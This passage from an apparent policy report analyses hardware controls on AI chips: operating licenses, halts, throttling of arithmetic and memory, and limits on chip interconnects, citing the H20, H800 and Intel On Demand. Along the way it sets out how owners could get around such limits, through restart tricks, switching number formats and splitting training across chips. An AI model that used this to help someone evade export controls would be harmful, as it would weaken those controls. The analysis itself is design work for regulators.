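A halt stops every workload, which is also the main objection to it. It stops a laboratory modeling proteins and a hospital reading scans along with a training run. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) call a complete shutdown too drastic, because not every threat requires one and other work on the same system would suffer. They consider it suitable for a threat that is both certain and severe, but a missing license is rarely evidence of either.

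Any mistaken lapse causes an outage. O'Gara and colleagues warn that false alerts from protective hardware could disrupt training even if they were rare on any one chip, because a cluster has thousands of chips. Security blocks make the problem worse because an honest owner needs every block to work, while an attacker has to defeat most of them. A cluster of 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each contains a billion blocks, so if one in a billion wrongly shut each week, one chip a week would fail on average. Petrie acknowledges that flawed blocks could stop legitimate use and expects ordinary chip-testing methods to control the risk. Designers could also let a chip switch off the small area around a faulty block and keep running, though an attacker would then have fewer blocks to defeat.

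Stopping all computation also gives the license provider more power than any milder response to a lapsed license would. Both of Petrie's papers suggest requiring several independent parties to sign each license, and Ansari thinks such rules could reduce any single party's control over the off-switch. Whether they do depends on how many signatures a license needs. Chips halt without a valid license, so if every party must sign, any one of them can stop the chips by refusing.

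If six of nine regulators must sign each license, a thief would need six keys to forge one, but any four regulators could halt every chip by refusing to sign. If all nine had to sign, any one of them could halt the chips alone. If one signature were enough, a halt would require all nine to refuse, but a single stolen key would be enough to forge a license. Requiring more signatures therefore makes licenses harder to forge but a halt easier to impose, and the parties have to decide which risk they fear more.

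Aarne and Petrie propose another arrangement for two blocs that distrust each other. Each would supply its own security processor, every operation would pass through both, and the device could lock if their outputs differed. This would keep either bloc from secretly unlocking chips, but a bloc might still be able to stop them by designing its processor to give a different output at a chosen moment, which would lock the device.

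If someone destroyed every copy of the signing keys, no one could sign a license that matched the public key wired into the silicon, and the chips would stay halted permanently. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places.

### Nvidia's objection and the replies

Nvidia made the best-known case against kill switches in August 2025. heise online's *Nvidia's response to China* reports that China's internet regulator had accused the company of building remote off-switches and extensive tracking into its chips, chiefly the H20, made for the Chinese market. On 6 August, MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reported that the regulator had summoned the company and that Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., had replied in a blog post.

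The post, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, was also aimed at American policymakers who wanted such controls. It says that the company's chips do not and should not have kill switches. It argues that a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because whoever captured it could shut down systems everywhere, and that foreign customers would stop trusting American technology. Reber compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He accepts features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because they are optional software under the user's control.

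Nvidia had a commercial reason to make this argument, since it was trying to reassure Chinese customers. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but some parts apply to an operating license better than others.

The charge of secrecy does not fit operating licenses well. The post objects to controls that can disable a chip "without user knowledge and consent", but an owner would know about an operating license from the day of purchase. CNAS had argued in January 2024 that such licenses require neither secret monitoring nor back doors, and compared them to existing technology such as the iPhone hardware that prevents people from installing unauthorized apps. Petrie adds that occasional license requests would probably bother owners less than giving a regulator remote access to their chips. The objection about consent is harder to answer, because if every advanced chip required a license, a buyer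 could know about the requirement and still have no alternative.

Nvidia's list of users, which includes MRI machines, air-traffic radar and games consoles, is broader than the proposals. CNAS would apply licenses primarily to data-center AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-center AI chips were less than 0.00025% of all chips made in 2023. But that total includes the cheap chips in household appliances, and the percentage is a poor guide to how many people depend on the high-end ones. A scanner with its own graphics chip would probably be exempt, but a hospital that sends its scans to a model in a data center would still depend on licensed chips.

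The warning about a single point of failure is the strongest part of the post, and the replies only partly address it. Backups protect against lost keys, shared signatures against theft, and long licenses against a short network failure. Petrie also suggests separate keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft would not expose them all. None of these measures helps if the provider makes a mistake, or if a government orders it to stop signing.

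Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993 with a built-in way for its agencies to read messages. Researchers found flaws in it, and O'Gara and colleagues write that it was never widely adopted. An operating license, by contrast, can stop a computation without revealing its contents. Petrie's security blocks hold only public keys, so the chip contains no secret to steal. However, they require each chip to send out about 10 kilobytes of random-looking numbers, and Petrie concedes that operators of isolated data centers might suspect that these numbers carry their data out.

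Nvidia's most direct critics don't defend a halt. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund answers the post's title with "Neither do we", and argues that the location checks in the Chip Security Act are harmless because they could not slow or stop a chip. Its support for tracking therefore does not imply support for operating licenses.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March defines a chip security mechanism broadly enough to include "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled" ones (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). An operating license might fit that definition if it also helped to detect diverted chips. The clause on kill switches would then be the main obstacle to requiring such a license.

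In March 2026, after the blog post, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him, though never in writing, that they could do the tracking. Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia's new Fleet Intelligence requirement goes beyond the optional, user-controlled features that Reber defended.

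## Slowing the chip: limits on clock speed, arithmetic and memory

Unlike a halted chip, a slowed one can keep processing a hospital's scans correctly, but its usefulness depends on how much it is slowed. A scan that normally takes two seconds to process would take 13 at 15% of normal speed, and more than three minutes at 1%. A chip also does arithmetic at one rate and fetches data from memory at another, and the speed of some work depends almost entirely on one of the two. A designer who limits the wrong rate might slow training very little while making ordinary services too slow to use.

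### Ways to slow a chip

Nvidia's data-center graphics processing units (GPUs) already have several controls that slow them. With one command, an administrator can lock the clock that paces the arithmetic cores at a chosen frequency, while the memory keeps its normal speed. In *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) tried settings from 1,980 megahertz down to 390, about 20% of the highest, on an H200, which is essentially an H100 with larger and faster memory. A limit of 1% of the top clock speed would mean about 20 megahertz, far below the lowest setting they tried, so a designer would probably have to combine a slower clock with another restriction.

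Power capping is the other standard control. The administrator sets a ceiling in watts, and the chip's driver lowers the clock whenever the chip would exceed it. Data centers use caps to run more machines on the same power supply. A cap is a poor way to throttle a chip because it barely slows work that draws little power. Ma and colleagues found that when an H200 was generating text and memory limited its speed, it drew only 147 to 292 of its rated 700 watts. Lowering the cap from 700 to 280 watts changed the speed by less than 3%. The cap had a substantial effect only when the chip was generating long answers to a large batch of requests, where it cut some models' output by up to 44%.

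Nvidia's GPUs also have a hardware slowdown that cuts the core clock to half or less when the chip overheats or the server's power supply signals an emergency. A failed license check could trigger the same circuit, which acts faster than a driver and is harder for software to override. But a large fleet running at half speed would still have far too much computing power, so the designer would have to add a much larger slowdown.

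Forced idle cycles, in which the chip works normally for a short burst and then stops, can slow it to any percentage of its normal speed. Working for one millisecond in every hundred limits both arithmetic and memory to 1%, as long as the pause also stops the circuits that copy data. Mild limits of this kind may not slow an operator's work, because chips are often idle anyway. In the H200 tests, the chip was busy less than half the time while generating short answers, because it kept waiting for the server to launch the next step. A 50% limit that counted those waits toward the required idle time would have had no effect.

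A chip could instead switch off its matrix units, the circuits that do most of the multiplication in a neural network. The H100 NVL, one version of the H100, has 528 of them, according to *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026). Chipmakers often disable units permanently to make a cheaper model, but a lapsed mode has to disable them reversibly. With every matrix unit off, the standard H100's ordinary arithmetic units can still do about 67 trillion 32-bit operations a second, or 7% of the matrix units' 16-bit speed. That is more than four times the 1.6% that would keep 100,000 chips under 10^25 operations in 180 days.

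Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes a chip can move to and from its memory each second, can be cut by slowing the memory's clock, closing some of its channels, or having the memory controller hold back requests once it has moved a set number of bytes. Closing channels would also cut the owner off from any data stored behind them, so holding back requests is less disruptive to a job that may resume soon.

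The owner operates the existing controls, so the owner can also unlock a locked clock. To use one of these controls for throttling, the designer has to put the setting where the owner can't reach it. Ansari describes a RAND suggestion to add logic to the H100's existing counters, with maximum values taken from the license. A limit that depends on timing also needs a clock the owner can't speed up. Petrie points out that AI chips probably have several clocks, which the chip could compare to detect tampering. According to O'Gara and colleagues, how owners might get around throttling on current chips is still an open research question.

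### Matching the limit to the work

O'Gara and colleagues adapted a list from the 2024 RAND report by Kulp and colleagues that matches each resource a meter might count to the work it tracks. The list is also useful for throttling, because limiting a resource slows the work that depends on it. The first two columns below follow their list, and the third gives work that could continue if the chip limited only that resource. PCIe connects a chip to the rest of its server, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of a job's state.

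| Resource | Work it tracks | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of floating-point units | High-accuracy matrix multiplication | Matrix work in integer formats |
| Uses of integer units | High-speed matrix multiplication | Training in floating-point formats |
| Bytes moved to and from memory | Weights, intermediate results, batches of data | Work that reuses data already on the chip, including much of training |
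| Bytes sent over the interconnect | Distributed training, distributed inference | Any job that fits on one chip |
| Bytes sent over PCIe | Saving checkpoints, distributed training, loading data | Jobs that seldom load or save anything |
| Energy | Overall use of the hardware | Work that draws little power, such as generating text |
| Clock cycles | Overall use of the hardware | Work that waits mostly for memory, if the memory has its own clock |

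Any specification should limit both floating-point and integer arithmetic. If a chip slowed only its floating-point arithmetic, an operator could run many trained models in integer formats and lose little.

### Operations per byte

A job's arithmetic intensity, the ratio of its arithmetic to its memory traffic, determines whether arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth limits it. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the H100 at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second and 3.35 trillion bytes a second of memory bandwidth, or about 295 operations for every byte fetched. Arithmetic speed limits jobs that need more operations per byte than that, while in jobs that need fewer, the arithmetic units spend part of their time waiting for memory.

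A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When it reads a prompt, all the tokens are available from the start, so the chip can fetch a weight once and use it for every token. Liu (2026), in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, puts this work at roughly 1,000 operations per byte, well into the range where arithmetic limits the chip's speed. Training is similar because the training text is also available in advance.

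When writing an answer, though, the model has to produce tokens one at a time, because each depends on the one before. For each token, the chip has to read every weight the model uses for that token and do one multiplication and one addition with it. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, so the chip does one operation per byte, though it could do 295.

Operators improve on this by serving many conversations in a batch. The chip fetches each weight once and uses it for every conversation, so a batch of 20 needs 20 operations per byte. On an H100 at full speed, the arithmetic units become the limit at a batch of about 295. If a lapse cuts arithmetic to 15% and leaves memory speed unchanged, that limit falls to 148 ÷ 3.35, or about 44, so the lapsed chip can still write text at full speed for up to about 44 conversations at once. At 64, each conversation runs at 69% of its former speed. The result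 is the same with 8-bit numbers, because each weight takes half as many bytes and the chip does twice as many operations a second.

The next table applies this calculation to several limits. It assumes a model that uses all its weights for every token, 1,000 operations per byte for training and processing prompts, and no other delays. Each percentage compares a chip whose license has lapsed with a licensed chip doing the same work.

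| Limit on an H100 | Training and reading prompts | Writing text, 1 conversation | Writing text, 64 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic at 15% | 15% | 100% | 69% |
| Matrix units off | 7% | 100% | 31% |
| Arithmetic at 1% | 1% | 100% | 5% |
| Memory bandwidth at 15% | 51% | 15% | 15% |
| Memory bandwidth at 1% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| Whole chip active 1% of the time | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Limiting memory bandwidth is a bad way to stop training. Bandwidth can fall to 30% of normal before training slows at all, and by then every chatbot on the chip is running at less than a third of its normal speed. An arithmetic limit does roughly what a regulator would want in a deliberate halt, because it slows training the most and spares small services. For a stolen chip, only the limit in the last row of the table comes close to being strict enough.

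Measurements on real chips support this. Ma and colleagues locked the H200's clock at 390 megahertz and found that three of five small models still wrote a single answer of about 1,000 tokens at essentially full speed. At 780 megahertz, nearly every combination of model and batch size slowed by about 1% or less. The idle gaps mentioned above absorbed some of the extra time, so better-tuned software might slow down more. Lowering the clock speed did slow the reading of prompts.

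An arithmetic limit would affect many current models even less than the table suggests, because they use only some of their weights for each token. Liu considers a model with 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active at a time, running on 16 of Nvidia's H20 chips, which have much weaker arithmetic than the H100. A model that used all its weights would reach the H20's arithmetic limit at a batch of about 37, but this one would reach it at about 225 conversations of 8,192 tokens each. In one common way of dividing the model among the chips, memory would run out first, at about 70 such conversations. With 64 conversations and memory running at 80% of its rated speed, the service would use 12% of the H20's arithmetic, which is less than 2% of an H100's. These figures are calculated rather than measured, but they suggest that a limit of 2% on arithmetic could have almost no effect on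 a large commercial service.

### The H20 as a test case

Nvidia has already sold a chip, the H20, that performs much like an H100 would if only its arithmetic were slowed after its license lapsed. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to comply with US export limits, which then depended mainly on arithmetic speed. The H20 can do about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, 15% of the H100's 989 trillion. Its memory is faster, at 4.0 trillion bytes a second compared with 3.35 trillion, and larger, at 96 gigabytes compared with 80.

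*The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the H20 about 20% ahead of the H100 at inference. That is almost exactly its advantage in memory bandwidth, as expected when the chips are mostly writing text in modest batches. The H20 loses this lead on long prompts. Liu calculates that 16 H20s would need at least 256 milliseconds to read a prompt of about 8,000 tokens with the large model described above, while 16 H100s would need at least 38. Liu also measured H20s in a working cluster, where they reached 81% of their rated memory bandwidth and 89% of their rated 8-bit arithmetic speed.

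An H20 cannot train a model faster than its peak speed allows. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of how filtering training data affects a model's safety, reports an average of 558 trillion operations a second per H100 during its training runs, or 56% of peak. An H20 running at its full peak speed would be 3.8 times slower than that, and one running at 56% of its peak would be 6.7 times slower. The study's main job took 128 H100s about five days, so 128 H20s would take roughly 19 to 34 days.

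That makes training harder but hardly prevents it. IFP reports that Tencent may have trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s. It calculates that this would have taken at least four months on a cluster kept below the US supercomputer threshold, which is about 2,700 H20s. IFP was arguing against a much larger sale, of about 1.3 million H20s to three Chinese companies. Those chips would have had the arithmetic capacity of 195,000 H100s. By the residual-capacity formula, they could perform about 1.2×10^27 operations in 180 days, more than the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. No single buyer would have had all of them, but the order shows that cutting arithmetic capacity to 15% does little to limit a buyer who can get hundreds of thousands of chips.

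IFP recommended adding memory bandwidth to the export limits because companies now use inference to generate training data and to improve models through trial and error. The government later took a similar approach. In January 2026, a new rule opened case-by-case review for chips sold to China if they stay below limits on both processing performance and memory bandwidth, with the bandwidth limit set at 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). For the same reason, a license that specifies a slowed mode needs to limit both processing performance and memory bandwidth.

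Chips with weak arithmetic are also becoming easier to use. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) lists three partnerships or product lines that this year began using one type of chip to process prompts and another to generate answers: Amazon with Cerebras, Nvidia's Rubin with its Groq 3 processors, and Intel with SambaNova. An owner with both licensed and lapsed chips could do the same, using the licensed chips to process prompts and the lapsed ones, with their memory at full speed, to generate answers. An arithmetic limit would then reduce this owner's inference capacity by a much smaller percentage than it reduces the lapsed chips' arithmetic speed, and some of the licensed chips would be free for training.

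### RAND's fallback to 1%

The best-known figure for a slowed mode is 1% of normal performance, which Ansari attributes to the RAND design for offline licensing that Kulp and six colleagues published in January 2024. The report's subtitle, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, states that its purpose is to find technical ways to exempt items in export categories 3A090 and 4A090, which cover advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. The license was thus meant for chips that a government might otherwise refuse to export, where the main fear is that a buyer will divert them.

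A limit of 1% suits that purpose fairly well. A smuggler with 1,000 lapsed chips can do only as much arithmetic as ten licensed ones, and a $30,000 chip that does $300 worth of work is barely worth stealing. An honest owner can still run diagnostics, copy out data and see that the chip isn't broken. A full halt can also allow these uses if a few functions are protected, but a 1% limit allows them with almost no extra engineering.

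A 1% limit is much weaker against large fleets. Under the same assumptions as before, it keeps the total below 10^25 operations in 180 days for fleets of up to about 160,000 H100-class chips, and below 10^26 for fleets of up to about 1.6 million. If the largest site keeps growing at its recent rate, it will pass 1.6 million chips in eight or nine months, sooner than a company could design a chip with the limit built in. The limit should therefore probably start well below 1%.

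The figure is also ambiguous without a definition of "performance". If it refers to arithmetic alone, an H100 can still do about three operations per byte read from memory, enough to write text for two or three conversations at full speed. A company serving thousands of customers would lose most of its capacity, but someone running one dangerous model privately might see no slowdown.

The details of the hardware could change this result. Matrix units work on blocks of a minimum width, so for a single conversation they do about eight operations per byte, seven of them wasted. Ma and colleagues saw this when they profiled the H200. An H100 limited to 1% of its matrix arithmetic would then generate text at a little over a third of its normal speed. A programmer could avoid the waste by moving the work to the ordinary arithmetic units, unless the limit covered those too. If the whole chip were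 active only 1% of the time, a model that normally generated 50 tokens a second would generate one every two seconds, whichever units it used.

### Intel On Demand

Al Ramiah and colleagues, like O'Gara and colleagues, cite Intel On Demand as a precedent. Intel offered it on its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors, either as a one-time activation or as metered use. The locked features included accelerators for encryption and compression, secure enclaves and some storage functions, according to HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*. A service described in Intel's technical documents also let the processor prove to an outside party that it was genuine and report the state of its firmware.

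The Intel precedent is weak evidence for a slowed mode. Customers without an Intel license went without a few extra features, whereas RAND's fallback would take away 99% of what the customer bought. A one-time activation also never lapses, so it doesn't show what happens when thousands of working chips slow down in the middle of a job. People had little reason to attack Intel's system, since they would only have gained faster file compression.

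Lenovo's *Enable Intel On Demand* tells customers that new features become active only after they turn the system off and on again. If an AI chip with a lapsed license also needed a restart to return to full speed after renewal, it would lose everything in its memory.

Intel seems to have abandoned the program. It archived the public code in November 2025, and its newer Granite Rapids processors lack the feature. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial Software Defined Silicon initiative*, On Demand probably never took off, and customers complained that they were paying twice for circuits already in the processor. Buyers of AI chips would have stronger grounds for that complaint.

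### Testing a slowed chip

A tester should first measure the same chip while its license is valid, because data sheets are a poor baseline. *LLMQ* (2025), a paper on training models with consumer GPUs, reports that a large matrix multiplication reached only three quarters of the rated speed on Nvidia's L40S, but 108% on the 5060 Ti. Judged by its rating, a fully licensed L40S would therefore appear throttled. Memory bandwidth is more predictable. *Benchmarking and Dissecting the Nvidia Hopper GPU Architecture* (2024) reports 90% to 92% of the theoretical bandwidth on three Nvidia chips.

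Chips with the same name can also differ. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026), a study of power caps, used H100s with a memory bandwidth of 2.41 trillion bytes a second rather than 3.35 trillion. The study did 50 complete runs at each setting on each of 16 chips, which is a good model for how often to repeat a test.

After the license runs out, the tester repeats the large multiplication in every number format, including integers. The H100 can also skip zeros that follow a set pattern, which doubles its rated speed, so the tester measures that separately. The tester then runs a large memory copy and some real workloads: a training step, a long prompt, and text generation for one, eight and 64 conversations. If 16-bit multiplication has dropped to 1% of the baseline but 8-bit multiplication is close to it, the operator can avoid the limit just by changing formats.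 If the memory copy is slow but multiplication is not, training still works. If multiplication and training are both slow but a single conversation runs at full speed, the limit may suit a deliberate halt, but it is inadequate for a stolen chip.

The tester has to time the work rather than rely on the settings the chip reports. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the H200 accepted every power cap, yet its clock stayed at about 1,830 megahertz in 13 of 15 cases. They also warn that common serving software stores the results of earlier prompts, so a repeated prompt needs almost no computation. With this storage on, their measurements understated the energy needed to read a prompt by more than a factor of ten. In a lapse test, reusing stored results could make a severe arithmetic limit look mild, so every prompt should be new.

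Someone other than the manufacturer should probably run these tests. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, already requires an independent lab in the United States to test the performance and security of H200-class chips before it approves their export to China.

The last test is to restart the chip repeatedly. Suppose the limiter allows 1% of full speed, averaged over an hour, and loses its count when the power goes off. The operator can use the hour's 36 seconds of full-speed work at once, restart the chip, and get another 36. If a restart takes five minutes, a chip that measured 1% in every other test can average about 11% of full speed.

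## Cutting the links between chips

A chip whose license has lapsed could keep its full speed but lose some or all of its links to other chips. It would still process a hospital scan in two seconds, but it could no longer join thousands of others to train one model.

The advantage of cutting the links is that the largest possible job is limited to what one pod can do alone, however many pods the owner has, because chips that can't exchange data can't pool their work. Under the assumptions used for residual capacity (40% utilization for 180 days), an isolated pod of 1,600 H100-class chips can perform just under 10^25 operations.

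A useful pod still has to take in questions and send out answers, and a channel that carries answers can also carry training updates. The designer therefore has to decide how much data may leave the pod and which part of the machine enforces the limit.

### The routes out of a chip

*When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?* (2026) gives the H100's data rates in bytes per arithmetic operation. Most of the speeds below are those rates multiplied by the chip's 989 trillion operations per second. The PCIe speed is the standard rating for the H100's connector.

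| Route | Speed per H100 | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink | 900 GB/s, both directions together | Chips in the same server or rack |
| PCIe | About 64 GB/s each way | The host computer, its disks and usually its network cards |
| Data-center network | 6 to 50 GB/s | Other servers in the building |
| Shared long-distance link | 0.016 to 0.16 GB/s | Other sites |

The NVLink ports are part of the chip, so its firmware could close them when the license lapses. That achieves little on its own because, as O'Gara and colleagues warn, an operator could send the data over PCIe to the host's processor and on to other chips. The chip could still exchange up to 50 gigabytes a second with the rest of the data center, as much as many large clusters have between servers.

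The chip has to keep PCIe open, because license requests, prompts and answers all use it. It can't easily detect whether the bytes it sends will end up on a disk or in another chip, but it can limit the total data rate. At 1 gigabyte a second, filling an H100's memory would take 80 seconds, which most owners could tolerate.

O'Gara and colleagues also suggest increasing the delay on PCIe. This would slow ordinary training, in which chips wait for one another at every step, but it would do little against methods that exchange data rarely. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models training over consumer internet connections with a delay of a tenth of a second, and finds that the delay has no significant effect because sending the data takes far longer.

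Network cards and switches could enforce the limit instead, but each can monitor only the devices directly connected to it. Cluster management software can monitor much more, but the owner runs it. Many data centers also mix equipment from several suppliers, so a rule that depends on one supplier's switches would not cover every link.

### Fixed pods, adjustable caps and withheld keys

In a fixed pod, each chip has a list of the chips it may exchange data with at full speed, and its traffic to any other chip is slow. The chips authenticate one another with keys held in their hardware. They also check for altered firmware or extra chips, and disable themselves if they find either. For an operating license, the list would exist from the start, but traffic to chips outside it would be slowed only after the license lapsed.

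Repairs are a problem for this design. Rahman cites Meta's report of 419 hardware failures in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or about one per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a pod of 256 chips would have a failure roughly every eight days. Someone has to be able to add a replacement to the list, even during a lapse, without letting the owner enlarge the pod. O'Gara and colleagues list this as an open research question.

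With an adjustable cap, each chip checks the identity of every chip it communicates with and accepts only a limited number of partners, which a regulator or another trusted party can raise. A valid license could allow thousands of partners, and a lapse could return the chip to a default of seven, enough for one eight-chip server.

The cap has to apply to the size of the whole connected group, not just to the number of partners each chip has. In a common way of combining training results, the chips form a ring and each one exchanges data only with its two neighbors. Such a ring can run through an entire data center. Group size is much harder for a single chip to determine than its own number of partners.

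Encryption would make either design harder to evade. Suppose chip 4417 encrypts everything it sends to other chips. It holds permanent keys for the chips in its pod, and its license supplies temporary keys for the rest of the cluster. When the license lapses, the chip erases the temporary keys and can no longer read data from outside the pod. A stricter version would erase the pod keys too. The chip must also refuse to send unencrypted data to other chips when it has no key. Otherwise, the link would keep working without encryption after the lapse.

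The H100 already has circuits that encrypt PCIe traffic, but it would need similar ones for NVLink. O'Gara and colleagues expect later chips to include them for commercial reasons, because customers want to protect models that run on several chips at once. Encryption can control which chips communicate directly, but the owner still has to receive answers in readable form, and that channel needs a speed limit.

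An attacker may need to compromise only one device per pod, because each pod can add up its own training results before sending them out, and that device could relay them for all the others. With a full halt, the attacker has to unlock every chip whose arithmetic they want to use.

The specification also has to limit the size of a pod. It should define that limit by computing power, because a manufacturer's standard pod can be too powerful to leave intact. Rahman lists Google's TPU v5p pod at 8,960 chips and about 4.1×10^18 operations a second. At 40% utilization, it could perform 2.6×10^25 operations in 180 days, somewhat more than GPT-4's training took.

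### The Commerce Department's request for comment

In October 2023, the US Commerce Department asked companies for designs of this kind as part of a rule that tightened controls on advanced chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The department wanted technical solutions that would keep buyers from combining large numbers of chips to train large general-purpose models. Chips with an adequate solution could then be exempt from the controls.

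The department's example was a product containing AI chips, processors and network cards, with fast links among as many as 256 AI chips. Communication with anything outside the product would be limited to 1 gigabyte a second in at least one direction, input or output. Each device might identify itself to the others with a digital signature, using a private key in tamperproof hardware. The department thought this could prevent the largest training runs while allowing small and medium ones. It asked how long such products would take to reach the market, what they would cost, whether anyone would buy them, and how to make them difficult to circumvent.

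The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) later extended the comment deadline from 18 December 2023 to 17 January 2024. That January, Kulp and colleagues at RAND published their version of the fixed pod, which they called a "fixed set".

The same rule dropped an older test based on link speed. According to CSET, a Georgetown University research center, Nvidia had designed its chips for China around that test. The department stopped treating moderately slow links as a reason to allow a chip's export, but it asked whether much slower links might be one.

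The department's example describes a permanent limit. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, which offers draft rule text for the same bureau, comes closer to describing a lapsed mode. Under that text, exporters could qualify for a larger quota if their chips had features to sharply reduce their performance, especially after someone moves them to a forbidden country, for example "by revoking an operating license and bottlenecking interconnect bandwidth". The quota in less trusted countries would rise from 200 H100-equivalents per company a year to about 1,700.

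A pod of 256 chips is still powerful. CNAS (2024) noted in a February comment that leading specialized models for writing code, predicting protein sequences or guiding robots needed only tens to hundreds of controlled chips to train. Anyone worried about a dangerous biological model would therefore want smaller pods than someone worried only about frontier training.

### How large a model one pod can train

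During training, a chip stores much more than the model's weights. A common setup uses 16 bytes per weight: two for the weight itself, two for its gradient (the calculated direction of change), four for a more precise copy of the weight, and eight for two running averages that smooth the changes. Dividing the available memory in bytes by 16 gives the largest number of weights that could fit, but the actual limit is lower because activations (intermediate results) also need memory.

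| Isolated group | Memory | Largest model | Operations in 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 80 GB | 5 billion parameters | 6×10^21 |
| Eight H100s | 640 GB | 40 billion | 5×10^22 |
| Rack of 72 GB200-generation chips | About 13,800 GB | About 860 billion | 1×10^24 |
| 256 H100s | 20,480 GB | 1.3 trillion | 1.6×10^24 |

Rahman's simulations imply similar figures, with models that take up 14 to 16 bytes of memory per parameter.

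Memory is a serious obstacle to training on a single chip or server, but for a rack the obstacle is time. A pod of 256 H100s has enough memory for a model larger than DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 Chinese model, but would need about a year to perform the 3.3×10^24 operations used to train it. Matching Grok 4's training compute would take more than 150 years. Isolating chips in pods of this size therefore stops frontier training, provided the pods really are isolated.

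Operators can partly get around the memory limits. *TRANSIT* (2026) describes software that keeps part of the training state in the host computer's ordinary memory, so a job can run on fewer chips. With slow network cards, eight chips using this method each did 161 trillion operations a second, compared with 112 trillion for each of 16 chips without it. But the method needs fast PCIe, so the cap that closes the route through the host would also make it impractical.

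### What a speed limit does to each step

In larger jobs, each pod usually has its own copy of the model and trains on a different share of the text. After every step, the pods average their gradients so that all the copies change in the same way. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the gradients take 200 gigabytes at two bytes each. When the pods average them around a ring, each pod sends nearly 400 gigabytes and receives as much.

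At 50 gigabytes a second the exchange takes eight seconds. At 1 gigabyte a second it takes 400.

The slowdown depends on how this compares with the time spent computing. If 16 pods of 256 H100s together process 16 million tokens per step at 40% utilization, the computation takes about six seconds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives a similar figure, 6.2 seconds, for a step in training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a larger model, on more chips. With a limit of 1 gigabyte a second per pod, the chips would be idle almost all the time, and training would take nearly 70 times as long.

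If the specification sets the same limit per chip instead of per pod, the limit is 256 times looser and has little effect. Each of the 256 chips in a pod can send its own 1/256 of the data, so the pod can send 256 gigabytes a second. The exchange then takes 1.6 seconds, and the chips can do most of it while they compute.

The mistake is easy to make because a chip's own traffic is the easiest for it to count. If each chip had its own limit, holding the whole pod to 1 gigabyte a second would mean each could send only about 4 megabytes a second. If the limit applied in both directions, loading 80 gigabytes onto a chip would take more than five and a half hours. A better design would let the chips share one allowance, or put a trusted gateway between the pod and the outside world.

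A limit of 1 gigabyte a second per chip is weak even if it covers every link and there are no pods. Training Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bytes per parameter requires at least 81 H100s. An operator could use pipeline parallelism, giving each chip one or two of the model's layers. For each token, a chip would send about 33 kilobytes to the next chip and the same amount in corrections to the previous one. At 40% utilization, it would process around 13,000 tokens a second and send about 0.9 gigabytes a second, just within the limit. Chips would lose some time waiting for the pipeline to fill and empty, but the limit would not prevent training.

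### The H800 and other partial cuts

Nvidia's H800 had slower links than the H100, but they were still fast. Nvidia made it for China under the earlier export rule. It did AI arithmetic at essentially the same speed as the H100, but had 400 gigabytes a second of NVLink bandwidth instead of 900. Its network cards could still carry about 50 gigabytes a second per chip.

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s in less than two months. According to the company's technical report, its engineers reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing blocks for moving data, sent each token to no more than four servers, and scheduled communication to overlap with computation. The main training stage took 2.66 million chip-hours and 3.3×10^24 operations, so each chip averaged about 345 trillion operations a second, or 35% of its 16-bit peak. That is lower than the 56% another team got from H100s on a much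 smaller job, but still workable.

The H800 is therefore good evidence against halving the speed of one kind of link. It is much weaker evidence about a 256-chip pod whose outside link is limited to 1 gigabyte a second, because each chip's share of that link is less than 1/12,000 of the bandwidth an H800 had through its network card.

Experiments and calculations suggest that training speed drops quickly as links get slower. In the *TRANSIT* tests, cutting the network cards from 50 to 12.5 gigabytes a second made ordinary training 1.5 times slower in one arrangement of chips and 2.4 times slower in another. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) models a trillion-parameter training run on 8,000 satellites with low-bandwidth links between them, and estimates that performance would fall by a factor of 100 to 1,000. These results are for training that exchanges data in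 roughly the usual way, but an operator who expects a lapse can change the training method.

### Training with little communication

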